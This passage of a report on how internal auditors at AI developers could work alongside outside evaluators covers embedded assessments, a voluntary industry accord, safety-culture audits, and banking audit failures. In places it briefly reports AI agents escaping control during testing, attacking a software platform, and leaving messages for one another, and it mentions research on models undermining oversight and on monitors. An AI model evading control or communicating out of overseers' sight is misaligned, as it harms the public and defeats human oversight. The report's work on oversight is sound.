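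On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. They wanted evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant commercial business with those companies, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. Anthropic could pay a fixed fee under these conditions, but Accenture's other business with Anthropic appears to break the second. Similarly, US securities rules let an accounting firm be an ordinary customer of a company it audits but bar the two from running a business together.

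Anthropic is also talking to METR about taking part at METR's own expense. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence too, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

An internal audit function could reduce Accenture's conflict of interest but not remove it. The audit committee could appoint Accenture, set its fee and receive its reports directly, and the CAE could track whether management fixes what Accenture finds. If the CAE relied on Accenture's work, Standard 9.5 would require them to record why, despite the conflict. Accenture should not also supply the outside specialists for internal audit, because one firm would then provide two checks that are supposed to be separate.

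OpenAI chose several smaller organisations, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR has also provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work.

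Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In audit terms, Goodfire's work would be advice to the first line rather than assurance. Internal auditors could check whether the researchers act on the findings, but the board shouldn't count them as another independent opinion.

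Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* has the most precise terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee.

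Critics pointed out that Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce says its own access is not "employee-like".

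OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they have learned informally. That answers part of the complaint about interviews but not the complaint about messages, because an evaluator who can't read messages has to know which employee to ask.

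These terms leave work for internal auditors. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, internal auditors could check the logs and report the answer to the board committee, even if OpenAI refused to confirm the claim. They could also review the company's log of access requests to see who refused each one and whether the stated security reason was plausible.

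Internal auditors should not decide whether to refuse outsiders' requests, because they would then be auditing their own refusals. They also should not sit in on outsiders' interviews, since an employee may want to talk about internal audit. After Transluce leaves in January 2027, its team will not be there to see whether OpenAI has fixed the problems Transluce found, but internal auditors could follow up on them for years.

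The arrangements differ most in who pays and what happens to the report.

| Who checks | What they check | Who pays | Who receives the report | What they may see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal audit function, under IIA standards | Risk management, controls and governance | The developer, with a budget the board approves | The board and senior management | In principle, everything the mandate requires |
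| METR, at Anthropic in 2025 | Anthropic's report on sabotage risk | METR, which accepts no money from AI companies | The public, after Anthropic's confidentiality review | The unredacted report, written answers, some test data, one interview |
| Accenture, at Anthropic from 2026 | Models, alignment and safeguards | Anthropic, for now | Not settled when Anthropic announced the partnership | Access comparable to an employee's, with no agreed standard |
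| Transluce, at OpenAI from December 2026 | OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce pays its staff, OpenAI provides computing power and workspace | OpenAI's safety committee in full, the public after redactions | A few models, selected tests, many transcripts |
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | The British government | The developer, and the public in part | Models and information that developers agree to share |

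### Does the White House Accord require internal audit?

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) gives its wording. The companies promise four "layers of controls and audits", the first of which is "robust internal controls" to monitor models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from hacking other systems. Such controls belong to the first and second lines. Internal audit examines them, so the phrase does not include it.

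The second layer is closer to internal audit. Each company will "empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems. Internal auditors check controls, but a team that also fixed them would be doing management's job and would later have to audit its own fixes. If "ensure" means only following up until managers have fixed the problem, internal audit could do it. A risk department could also do it, because the promise does not require the team to be independent of senior management.

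Internal auditors appear in the fourth layer, where an independent committee of the board receives reports from those who operate the controls and from "the internal and external auditors and evaluators". The drafters apparently assumed that each company would have internal auditors, but did not say whether they meant the team in the second layer. A company with either a full internal audit function or a risk team that reports to the committee could reasonably claim to comply. The EU's Code of Practice also leaves open who does the assessing.

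The committee would learn more if the company kept the internal team and internal audit apart. A risk team could be the internal team, and internal audit could check its work and report to the committee separately. This would cost a large developer little, because most such companies already have people who test and monitor their controls.

The third layer is an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The Accord neither establishes a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, although the companies promise to meet regularly to agree standards (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The Accord is voluntary and fits on one page. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution"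 crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Internal auditors could still use the Accord as a criterion, because the companies signed it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports OpenAI's claim that its embedded assessments support its commitment to independent assessment. An auditor would compare those assessments with the Accord. The Accord covers controls in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, while the four assessors concentrate on alignment, monitoring and models' internal workings. OpenAI may have other outsiders checking its biological safeguards, and the auditor would ask management who they are and what they have tested.

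### State laws and government institutes

Several US states now require developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, and Crowell & Moring notes that Illinois also requires safety audits under SB 315. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 address who is fit to do the auditing, and the firm reports that the state signed laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation.

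For audits that the law requires, internal auditors could prepare the evidence, check beforehand that the records are complete and follow up on the findings. They could not replace an independent outside auditor, because they are employees, whatever their reporting line. The company's lawyers may also want to keep internal audit reports confidential in case of litigation, but an outside auditor can't rely on internal audit work without seeing the working papers. Before the first legally required audit, while there is no embarrassing finding to protect, the audit committee should decide what the outside auditor can see.

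A state that validates auditors also makes it easier for a CAE to rely on them, because the CAE could spend less time checking their qualifications. The CAE would still have to ask what each auditor examined, since even a validated auditor who has seen only a summary cannot assess what it leaves out.

Government institutes bring knowledge that companies and their consultants may lack. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and studies their safeguards. It does this by agreement with developers, not as a regulator. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI named the UK institute and its American counterpart among its outside testers. OpenAI said that testers of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final launch candidates.

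Internal auditors could verify statements like that one and check whether the company dealt with the institute's findings before launch. The institute could ask for the auditors' evidence that a safeguard was still in place six months after its own test, when it no longer had access.

Internal audit and a government institute should not share everything. Government testers may know from intelligence agencies how real attackers work, and may be able to tell a company only that its filter failed. The chief audit executive would then have to report a serious finding without knowing the attack behind it, and could verify only that managers had changed the filter and that the institute had tested it again. Internal auditors should also let management decide what the company tells the government, unless the law requires disclosure or the board has asked them to report directly. If the auditors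 became the institute's informal source inside the company, managers would be more guarded with them.

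## Can internal auditors assess safety culture?

Auditors can establish that someone released a model without approval, but they may not be able to tell from the records why colleagues who noticed kept quiet. Safety culture is what people in a company do and say about risk when caution has a downside for them, such as a delayed launch or a smaller bonus. It affects every control that depends on a person, since a head of safety with the authority to refuse a release may not dare to use it.

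### What the profession expects

The IIA's *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement* (2025), in force from 15 December 2026, covers part of this subject. It replaces the vague idea of culture with observable behaviour, meaning people's actions, decisions and interactions. Auditors who give assurance on such behaviour must follow it alongside the Standards. For advisory work, the IIA only recommends its topical requirements, according to the accounting firm UHY (2026). Another firm, Rehmann, explains that an earlier requirement, on cybersecurity, binds only audit functions that adhere to the Standards. An AI developer whose auditors don't claim to adhere to them could presumably ignore this one too.

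The requirement sets minimum criteria for evaluating the governance, risk management and control processes related to behaviour, not the behaviour itself. As with a release gate, auditors also need to examine what happens in practice, because engineers may avoid even a well-designed hotline if they believe using it would end their careers.

The UK's Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors has a code of practice, which began in 2013 as guidance for financial firms, that puts risk and control culture within the scope of internal audit. Under the code, auditors should consider whether appraisal, pay, decisions and the "tone at the top" fit the company's stated values and its appetite for risk.

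Auditors can run a separate culture engagement or add questions about behaviour to their other audits. The IIA's newsletter *Tone at the Top* (2025) says its requirement is meant to cover both. A separate engagement lets auditors compare teams across the company, but everyone knows its subject, so managers can prepare. Questions in an ordinary audit concern a particular event ("Who decided to shorten this test, and what did you think of that?") and are harder to answer with a slogan. They also take less time. In the invented annual plan with 4,700 of 4,800 hours committed, the spare 100 hours would allow 20 hours of such questions in each of the five engagements, while a separate review would displace one of them. A developer could ask the questions every year and commission a separate review when several teams' answers point to the same problem.

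### Records and impressions

As in tests of other controls, the strongest evidence of safety culture comes from records made at the time. What people tell an auditor is an impression, though it may explain the records or show where to look.

| Evidence | Kind | What it can show | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overridden objections | Record | Who overruled whom, and for what reason | Staff may never have written their objections down |
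| Overdue audit findings | Record | Which repairs managers postpone | Some repairs take a long time |
| Pay and promotion data | Record | What the company rewards | People's jobs and performance differ |
| Near-miss reports, about events that could have caused harm but didn't | Record | What staff notice and choose to report | A rise can mean more danger or more openness |
| Surveys | Impression | How common a belief is in each team | Distrustful staff may not answer |
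| Confidential interviews | Impression | Why people acted as they did | Fear, loyalty or a grievance can shape the answers |
| Exit interviews | Impression | What people say once they are leaving | Some leavers want a reference, others are angry |

Pay data are especially important because bonuses can lead staff to ignore their training, as happened at Wells Fargo, the US bank whose employees opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for.

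Survey percentages can look more reliable than they are, because staff who don't answer may feel differently from those who do. If 60% of staff answer and 80% of them would feel safe reporting a skipped test, but only half of the rest would, the figure for the whole company is 68%. Auditors should report the response rate next to the result, and shouldn't publish results for a team so small that its manager could guess who said what.

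Randomised response, a survey method dating from the 1960s, is a partial remedy for guarded answers. The auditors ask, "Have you kept quiet about a safety problem in the past year?" Each employee tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is truthful or due to the coin, but if nobody had kept quiet, about 50% would say yes. If 60% say yes, about 20% of staff have kept quiet, since the extra ten points come from the half who answered truthfully. The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 200 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 34%, whereas 200 honest answers to a direct question would have given about 14% to 26%.

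### Is culture too vague to audit?

Internal auditors can give assurance on specific behaviour, but they should not sign a statement that the safety culture is sound. Sceptics object that culture has no agreed criteria and that staff guard their answers, so an auditor's conclusion is only an opinion. The objection about criteria is right for "safety comes first", which no record could contradict, but wrong for "nobody shortens a required test without a written reason", which auditors can check against records. Meeting such a narrow criterion still doesn't show that the culture is sound, because a company whose employees follow every rule but never ask an awkward question would meet it.

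Employees' guarded answers matter less when auditors start from records and use interviews to explain them. However, records don't include objections that people decided not to raise, and in a company where people are afraid to speak up, those objections may be the most important evidence.

Experience in finance suggests that companies find it hard to judge their own culture. In 2018 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, asked 36 financial institutions to assess their governance, accountability and culture. In 2019 it concluded from their answers that the institutions did not understand their risk culture well, and that some of the weaknesses they admitted were long-standing. These self-assessments were not internal audits, so they do not show whether auditors would judge culture better.

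An AI developer could test its auditors' judgement of safety culture. Suppose the auditors rate the culture of 30 teams and call ten of them weak, without telling anyone outside the board. Over the next year, 12 teams have a serious control failure. If the ratings were unrelated to failures, about four of the 12 would come from the weak group, and the chance of eight or more coming from it would be about 0.3%. The auditors should count only failures that monitors or outsiders detected, because counting self-reported failures would make honest teams look worst. They would also have to compare teams with similar work, because a team that runs dangerous tests can have more failures than a finance team whatever its culture.

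### An engagement with three questions

In this invented example, a developer's internal auditors first examine whether staff cut safety steps or move the launch when the two conflict. They list every test and review that the company's procedures required in the past year, and separate those due in the two weeks before an announced launch from the rest. Staff shortened or skipped 15 of the 60 steps due in those two weeks (25%) and six of the 90 due at other times (7%). Some of these cuts may have been sensible, since a test can turn out to be redundant, so the auditors read the file on all 21. They also count how often the company moved the launch instead. They report a finding for any step that staff cut without a written reason from someone with the authority to accept the risk, and for the gap between 25% and 7% if managers can't explain it.

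The auditors also examine what happens to employees who raise safety objections. They collect objections from release files, emails and the hotline, and check whether each one received an answer. They then compare promotion rates. Of 24 employees who objected, four have since been promoted, compared with 40% of colleagues at the same grade. If objecting made no difference, the chance of four or fewer promotions would be about 1.3%. The gap could have causes other than retaliation, because people who object may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the auditors also read the appraisal files. Findings would include unanswered objections, a promotion gap that the files don't explain, and the dismissal of an objector for conduct that the company had tolerated in someone who had not objected.

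Auditors can also check whether employees report problems before someone else discovers them. They take every incident that monitors, customers or other outsiders found and search engineers' messages for signs that a colleague had noticed it earlier. Suppose an engineer saw agents leaving messages for one another. If she took it for a fault, she made an honest mistake and needs training. If she suspected it was more than a fault but said nothing because the last person to delay a launch had suffered for it, the auditors have a finding about culture. A busy team with no near-miss reports in a year also warrants a closer look.

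An outside specialist should conduct at least some of the interviews, to offset the auditors' familiarity with the company. The audit report should separate what interviewees said from what records confirm. For example, it might state that nine of 30 interviewees described pressure to shorten tests, and that records confirm four of the cases.

### California's case against OpenAI

An audit of safety culture at OpenAI would start with a large and disputed public record. California sued the company on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the Hugging Face attack as the predictable result of an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that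 its safeguards could not contain its models, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He denied that the company had stonewalled the investigation and said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He also said OpenAI had not found another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. In Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new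 lawsuit*, Pusateri said that since that attack, OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Auditors would find some of these claims much easier to check than others. They could test each alleged breach of internal policy by comparing the policy with the records of the tests it covered. The figure of 80 is harder to interpret. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Auditors would want to know how OpenAI defined a loss of control, how soon staff reported each case and how many test runs the company searched, since a company that searches harder will find more cases.

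The claim that OpenAI puts growth first is an inference from such facts. Pusateri compares OpenAI with other labs, and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta suggest that the technology is part of the cause. But competitors may have similar cultures, and the comparison doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI broke its own rules.

### The October dismissals

In 2024, nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness and of using restrictive agreements to keep departing employees quiet (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*, 2024). Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team, wrote when he resigned that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". Whistleblowers also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that staff needed permission to report problems to the authorities.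 OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' rights and that it had already changed its processes. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the gag clauses (The Decoder, *Whistleblowers urge swift SEC action against OpenAI's alleged employee silencing tactics*). Auditors could settle much of this dispute by reading a sample of exit agreements from before and after the change.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. They were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni and Korbak said publicly that they believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported that month. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and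 worried that the company would search their personal phones. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he recalls hearing in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Their statement gave no details of the breach (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Some public evidence supports OpenAI. Three weeks before the announcement, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so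 (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI signed METR as one of its embedded evaluators.

Neither side has published enough for outsiders to decide. Internal auditors could read the investigation file without exposing anyone's personal details. They would check who opened the investigation and when, whether the investigators were independent of the managers the three had criticised, what the policy said at the time, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other employees. If OpenAI had only warned those employees, the auditors would have a finding even if all three had broken the rules.

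The dismissals, justified or not, could also have frightened other employees. Auditors could count hotline reports, written objections and approved contacts with outside researchers before and after October. If reports fell from 40 in one quarter to 22 in the next, the cause could be fear or a quieter testing schedule, so the auditors would compare reports from teams whose workload had not changed.

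xAI has faced a claim similar to those against OpenAI. In June 2026, former engineer Devin Kim sued the company, alleging that it had fired him for pressing for safety measures, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on the subject (The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*).

A lawsuit limits the confidentiality auditors can promise the people they interview. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the California case could produce a fuller account of events through discovery, when each side can demand the other's evidence. That evidence could include an auditor's interview notes. Auditors at OpenAI would have to tell employees this before asking whether they feel safe speaking up, and some employees would then say less.

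## What happens when internal auditors confront senior management?

Auditors who discover that executives have broken the rules still have to get someone to act. In 2002, internal auditors at WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, did so in less than four weeks despite resistance from the finance chief. Wells Fargo's auditors knew for about three years that staff were cheating customers, but did not test the branches where it happened. At Danske Bank, auditors confirmed a whistleblower's report, but the bank took more than a year to shut down the business he had complained about.

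### WorldCom: from a strange term to a public announcement

The fullest account is *Report of Investigation* by Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), who joined WorldCom's board after the company's accounting fraud came to light and investigated it. They found more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries from 1999 to 2002.

The entries the auditors discovered concerned line costs, the fees WorldCom paid other companies to carry its customers' calls. A company should deduct running costs like these from its profit immediately. From early 2001, finance staff moved some of them into asset accounts, as if WorldCom had bought equipment. A company deducts the cost of an asset gradually, so a $100 fee treated as an asset that lasts ten years reduces quarterly profit by $2.50 instead of $100.

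WorldCom's internal audit unit was badly placed to notice the fraud. Its head, Cynthia Cooper, reported in most respects to Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer who directed it. Until 2002 her team mostly examined operations, such as spending in the field, and left the accounts to the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen. WorldCom had 3,111 employees per internal auditor, compared with 1,639 at similar companies. In March 2002 the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, recommended halving the unit's budget, according to committee minutes reported by the Los Angeles Times (2002).

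Staff who suspected the accounts were false did not tell the auditors. Some believed that internal audit answered to Sullivan, and one told the investigators that going to the auditors would have put his job at risk. Troy Normand, who worked in finance, took his concerns to Sullivan himself, according to a memo by Cooper that CNN (2002) described.

The auditors had already come close in 2001. During an audit of capital spending, they received a chart that attributed $2.3 billion, about a third of the company's total, to "Corporate". An audit manager, Glyn Smith, asked what the money had bought. Beresford and colleagues could not establish what he was told, but a revised chart cut the figure to $204 million. The final audit report gave $174 million, with a footnote saying this excluded line costs and other items. A careful reader might have asked why line costs had been in a table of capital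 spending. But the auditors wanted the chart only as background, and one employee said the team was wary of digging in Sullivan's "backyard".

In May 2002 Cooper brought forward the follow-up audit and widened it to include some of the accounting. People gave the investigators different reasons for this, including doubts left over from 2001, a letter from the securities regulator, and an earlier dispute in which Sullivan had screamed at Cooper over money set aside for unpaid bills.

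On 29 May, a member of the finance staff explained a gap between two spending reports as "prepaid capacity", a term new to the auditors. He and a colleague said they did not understand it, although both had worked on the entries, and referred the auditors to David Myers, the controller (head of accounting). Myers emailed Cooper to question whether the audit was worth doing. On 11 June (the date given in Fox News' *Panel*), Sullivan asked her to wait until the third quarter and then examine only the second quarter's figures, saying that management had some things to "clean up" in a restructuring. By then, he could have written off the false assets in the restructuring and left the earlier accounts uncorrected.

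Cooper carried on. Gene Morse, a manager on her team, got access to the computerised journal of accounting entries and quickly found the first transfer because the sums were huge and round. WorldCom's staff had refused Andersen's repeated requests for access to the company's general ledger. In her memoir, *Extraordinary Circumstances* (2008), Cooper describes the team working at night to avoid attracting attention.

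According to WorldCom's *Sworn Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1)*, Cooper and Smith contacted Max Bobbitt, chair of the board's audit committee, on 12 June. Bobbitt put Cooper in touch with Farrell Malone of KPMG, which had replaced Andersen as outside auditor four weeks earlier. Both men encouraged her to continue but wanted more information before taking the matter to the full committee.

Five days later, Cooper and Smith went to see the accountant who had made one of the entries. She did not know what it was for and sent them to her director, who sent them to Myers. They went straight from one office to the next, which left the three little time to agree on a story. Myers told them he had no support for the entries and would not create any. He said he was uncomfortable with them, but that the entries had been hard to stop once they began.

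Sullivan argued in his defence that WorldCom had leased capacity to earn revenue in later years, and should therefore record the cost in those years. Some directors without accounting training found this reasonable, and some thought KPMG didn't understand the industry. Malone replied that even if the theory were defensible, the company had no documents to support the entries. When Myers suggested that he would have to create some, Malone said he had no interest in fabricated support. Sullivan asked Bobbitt for a few more days before he told the committee, and Bobbitt refused. The general counsel ordered Sullivan, Myers and others in finance to preserve their records.

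On 24 June Andersen withdrew its opinion on the 2001 accounts. The next day the board dismissed Sullivan, accepted Myers's resignation and announced that WorldCom had wrongly moved $3.852 billion over five quarters. The company filed for bankruptcy within a month and later found another $3.831 billion in misreported earnings.

### Why it worked, and why it took so long

Cooper's team succeeded partly because it went beyond its usual operational audits, which would have given it no reason to open the journal. The auditors could also look up the entries themselves, whereas Andersen depended on what the finance department chose to hand over.

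Circumstances also helped Cooper. Ebbers had resigned in April, so the board no longer deferred to him. KPMG had never approved the old accounts, so Malone could condemn them without admitting a mistake. Bobbitt had already backed Cooper in her earlier dispute with Sullivan. If Ebbers had still been in charge and Andersen had still been the auditor, the same evidence might have led to a longer argument.

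WorldCom's failure was therefore in detection. Once the auditors had evidence, they escalated it within two weeks, and the board acted within two more. But the fraud had run for about three years, and Beresford and colleagues blame the way the company had set up internal audit. Besides the reporting line, the narrow scope and the shortage of staff, they criticise the audit committee, which met for three to five hours a year and had little say in the unit's priorities. They found that two of the unit's first audits of financial matters uncovered serious problems, which suggests that it could have exposed the fraud much earlier if it had been allowed to do such audits.

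### Wells Fargo: a known risk that nobody tested

Wells Fargo had the reporting line that WorldCom lacked. David Julian, its chief auditor from 2012, answered to the chair of the board's audit committee and led a department of about 1,100 people. But in the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), acting head Michael Hsu found that Julian and Paul McLinko, who was responsible for auditing the retail bank, had recklessly failed to do their jobs.

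Thousands of employees, under pressure to meet sales goals, had opened millions of accounts without customers' consent. The auditors had several warnings of this. In January 2013 the bank's head of investigations told McLinko's team that dishonest selling was his number one concern. The *Los Angeles Times* published two articles about it later that year, and from 2014 the bank's own risk committee listed it among the highest risks. Hsu accepted that one audit in 2013 had been adequate, but found that later audit plans missed the place where most of the cheating occurred.

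| Year | What the auditors planned to cover | What they left untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | Telephone sales, online sales, incentive pay | Accounts opened in branches, and whether sales goals were reasonable |
| 2015 | Accounts opened in branches, business banking sales | Sales practices in branches, which the team dropped from the audit in October |
| 2016 | Business banking, telephone and online sales, complaints, hotline reports | Accounts opened in branches |

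The October 2015 change is the most revealing. In June, the OCC had told the bank in writing that its auditors had limited oversight of sales practices. The bank promised a comprehensive approach and named McLinko as one of those responsible. Four months later, he approved removing sales practices from the only audit that would have tested them in branches. Julian testified that he did not learn of this until March 2016. Meanwhile, the board's audit committee read in two more reports that the audit would focus on "account opening and sales practices".

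The directors also heard unjustified reassurance. According to another executive and handwritten minutes, Julian told the board's risk committee in May 2015 that his team's work on sales had found nothing systemic. That October his department rated the bank's management of the problem as "needs improvement" but did not tell the board.

Hsu also found that McLinko had grown too close to the managers he audited. He told his staff that he wanted the retail bank to see them as "more of a partner" than an auditor, and assured its head that she would find no surprises in reports to the board. The final version of one audit report included changes that the retail bank's risk officer had made to the draft.

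The auditors offered two defences that could easily come up at an AI developer. Julian argued that monitoring the business, rather than testing its controls, was appropriate while the controls were changing. Hsu replied that auditors would then never test a process that kept changing, even if it harmed customers. An AI developer rewrites its safety procedures so often that its auditors could use this excuse every year. Both auditors also argued that the board already knew about the problem and that repeating the point would distract from more useful warnings. Hsu answered that warnings about a danger that had lasted nearly four years needed repeating. But repetition alone might not have helped. The directors had probably seen the newspaper articles, but those articles could not have shown them that no auditor had checked the branches.

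The auditors had another way to put pressure on management. Julian sat, without a vote, on a committee that advised on executives' bonuses. In 2016 it recommended cutting the retail risk officer's incentive pay by only 4%, or $9,100. Hsu found that Julian had not told the committee about three critical findings he knew of, including his own department's rating.

In 2020 the OCC sought penalties of $2 million from Julian and $500,000 from McLinko. It later raised its demands, and Hsu imposed $7 million and $1.5 million in January 2025. Both men appealed to a federal court. In April the OCC settled for $100,000 and $50,000, and neither man admitted wrongdoing, according to Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025). The settlements ended the appeals, so no court decided whether Hsu was right.

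In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, Julian says the OCC raised its demand to punish him for refusing to settle and blamed him to hide its own poor supervision. He has some evidence for the second claim. In May 2015 an OCC examiner wrote that management was the problem and that blaming audit meant trying to "pin the tail" on the wrong donkey. The OCC admitted in 2017 that it had been slow to act. The agency maintains that its case was fully supported. The small settlement may reflect the cost and legal risk of a long appeal as much as the strength of the evidence.

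Julian's words are the best evidence on whether the auditors tested the branches. When the scandal broke in September 2016, he wrote to a colleague that he would like to say they had tested for such activity, but "I don't think we did". Wells Fargo failed first in choosing what to test and then in escalating the problem. If Julian is right that the directors already knew how serious it was, their response was also at fault, because they could have ordered the missing audit themselves.

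### Danske Bank: a confirmed warning

Howard Wilkinson ran the trading unit at the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. In December 2013 he reported to head office that the branch was dealing with foreign customers who hid their identities. Internal auditors visited in early 2014 and confirmed the problem, finding that the branch could not properly identify the people behind some customers or the source of their money.

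The bank later hired the Danish law firm Bruun & Hjejle to investigate. In its *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), the firm estimated that about €200 billion in payments passed through such customers' accounts between 2007 and 2015, and considered a large part of them suspicious. It found that the bank had not properly investigated Wilkinson's allegations and had wound down the business gradually, largely in 2015. In 2022 Danske pleaded guilty in the United States to deceiving American banks about its controls and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

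The auditors were late, since Danske had acquired the branch in 2007, but the more serious failure was the leaders' slow response after the auditors had confirmed the warning. Bruun & Hjejle concluded that the chairman, the chief executive and the board had not broken their legal duties to the bank. A company's leaders can therefore respond too slowly to a confirmed finding without doing anything a court would punish. Even a good audit has limits, because the auditors could recommend an investigation but couldn't close an account.

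### How common is the pressure?

For *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed about 500 chief audit executives in North America on behalf of the IIA's research foundation. About 55% said they had been told at least once to leave out or change an important finding, and 17% said it had happened three or more times. Nearly half had been told not to audit an area they considered high-risk. Chief executives and chief financial officers were among the most frequent sources of pressure, but some respondents named board members.

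These figures don't measure how often auditors gave in. Some of the requests may have been justified, since managers sometimes have good reason to dispute a finding. People who had experienced pressure may also have been more willing to answer. But even if the true share were half as large, more than a quarter of audit heads would have faced such an instruction. An AI developer's board should therefore expect its CAE to come under pressure at some point.

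Senior managers may do more damage by telling auditors to avoid an area than by telling them to change a finding. An altered finding usually leaves a draft that someone can compare with the final report, as Wells Fargo's did. If the audit never takes place, the only trace is a gap in the audit plan, which directors will notice only if they know what should have been there.

### What a developer could arrange in advance

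A company can't count on having an auditor as persistent as Cooper, but it can arrange some of what helped her. Auditors should have standing permission to read the systems that record tests, releases and incidents, so they don't have to explain to the research department what they're looking for. The chair of the audit committee should know the CAE well enough to take an unexpected call seriously. The company also needs an outside specialist already on contract who had no part in the decision under audit, because finding one and arranging secure access could take longer than the whole WorldCom affair did.

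The Wells Fargo case suggests that auditors should be free to widen an audit when they find something odd, but that anyone who narrows one should have to tell the committee what they removed and why. The IIA's requirement that boards approve significant changes to the annual plan might not catch a narrowed audit, because it can stay in the plan under the same title. The Danske case suggests that the board should set a deadline for management to act on a serious finding, and decide beforehand which activities will stop if management misses it, such as accepting new customers or releasing new models.

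Wells Fargo's internal auditors had a much better reporting line than WorldCom's but did worse. This comparison covers only two companies, but it suggests that directors should ask what their auditors have actually tested. Reporting lines may still matter, since WorldCom's bad one probably delayed the discovery of its fraud.

### When nobody can prove the danger

The WorldCom dispute could be settled quickly because accounting has agreed rules and Myers admitted he could not support the entries. Suppose instead that auditors at an AI developer believe a dangerous-capability test was too short to justify a release, while the head of research believes a longer test would give the same result. Both may be sincere, so the head of research would have nothing to admit, and no outside expert can say with certainty who is right.

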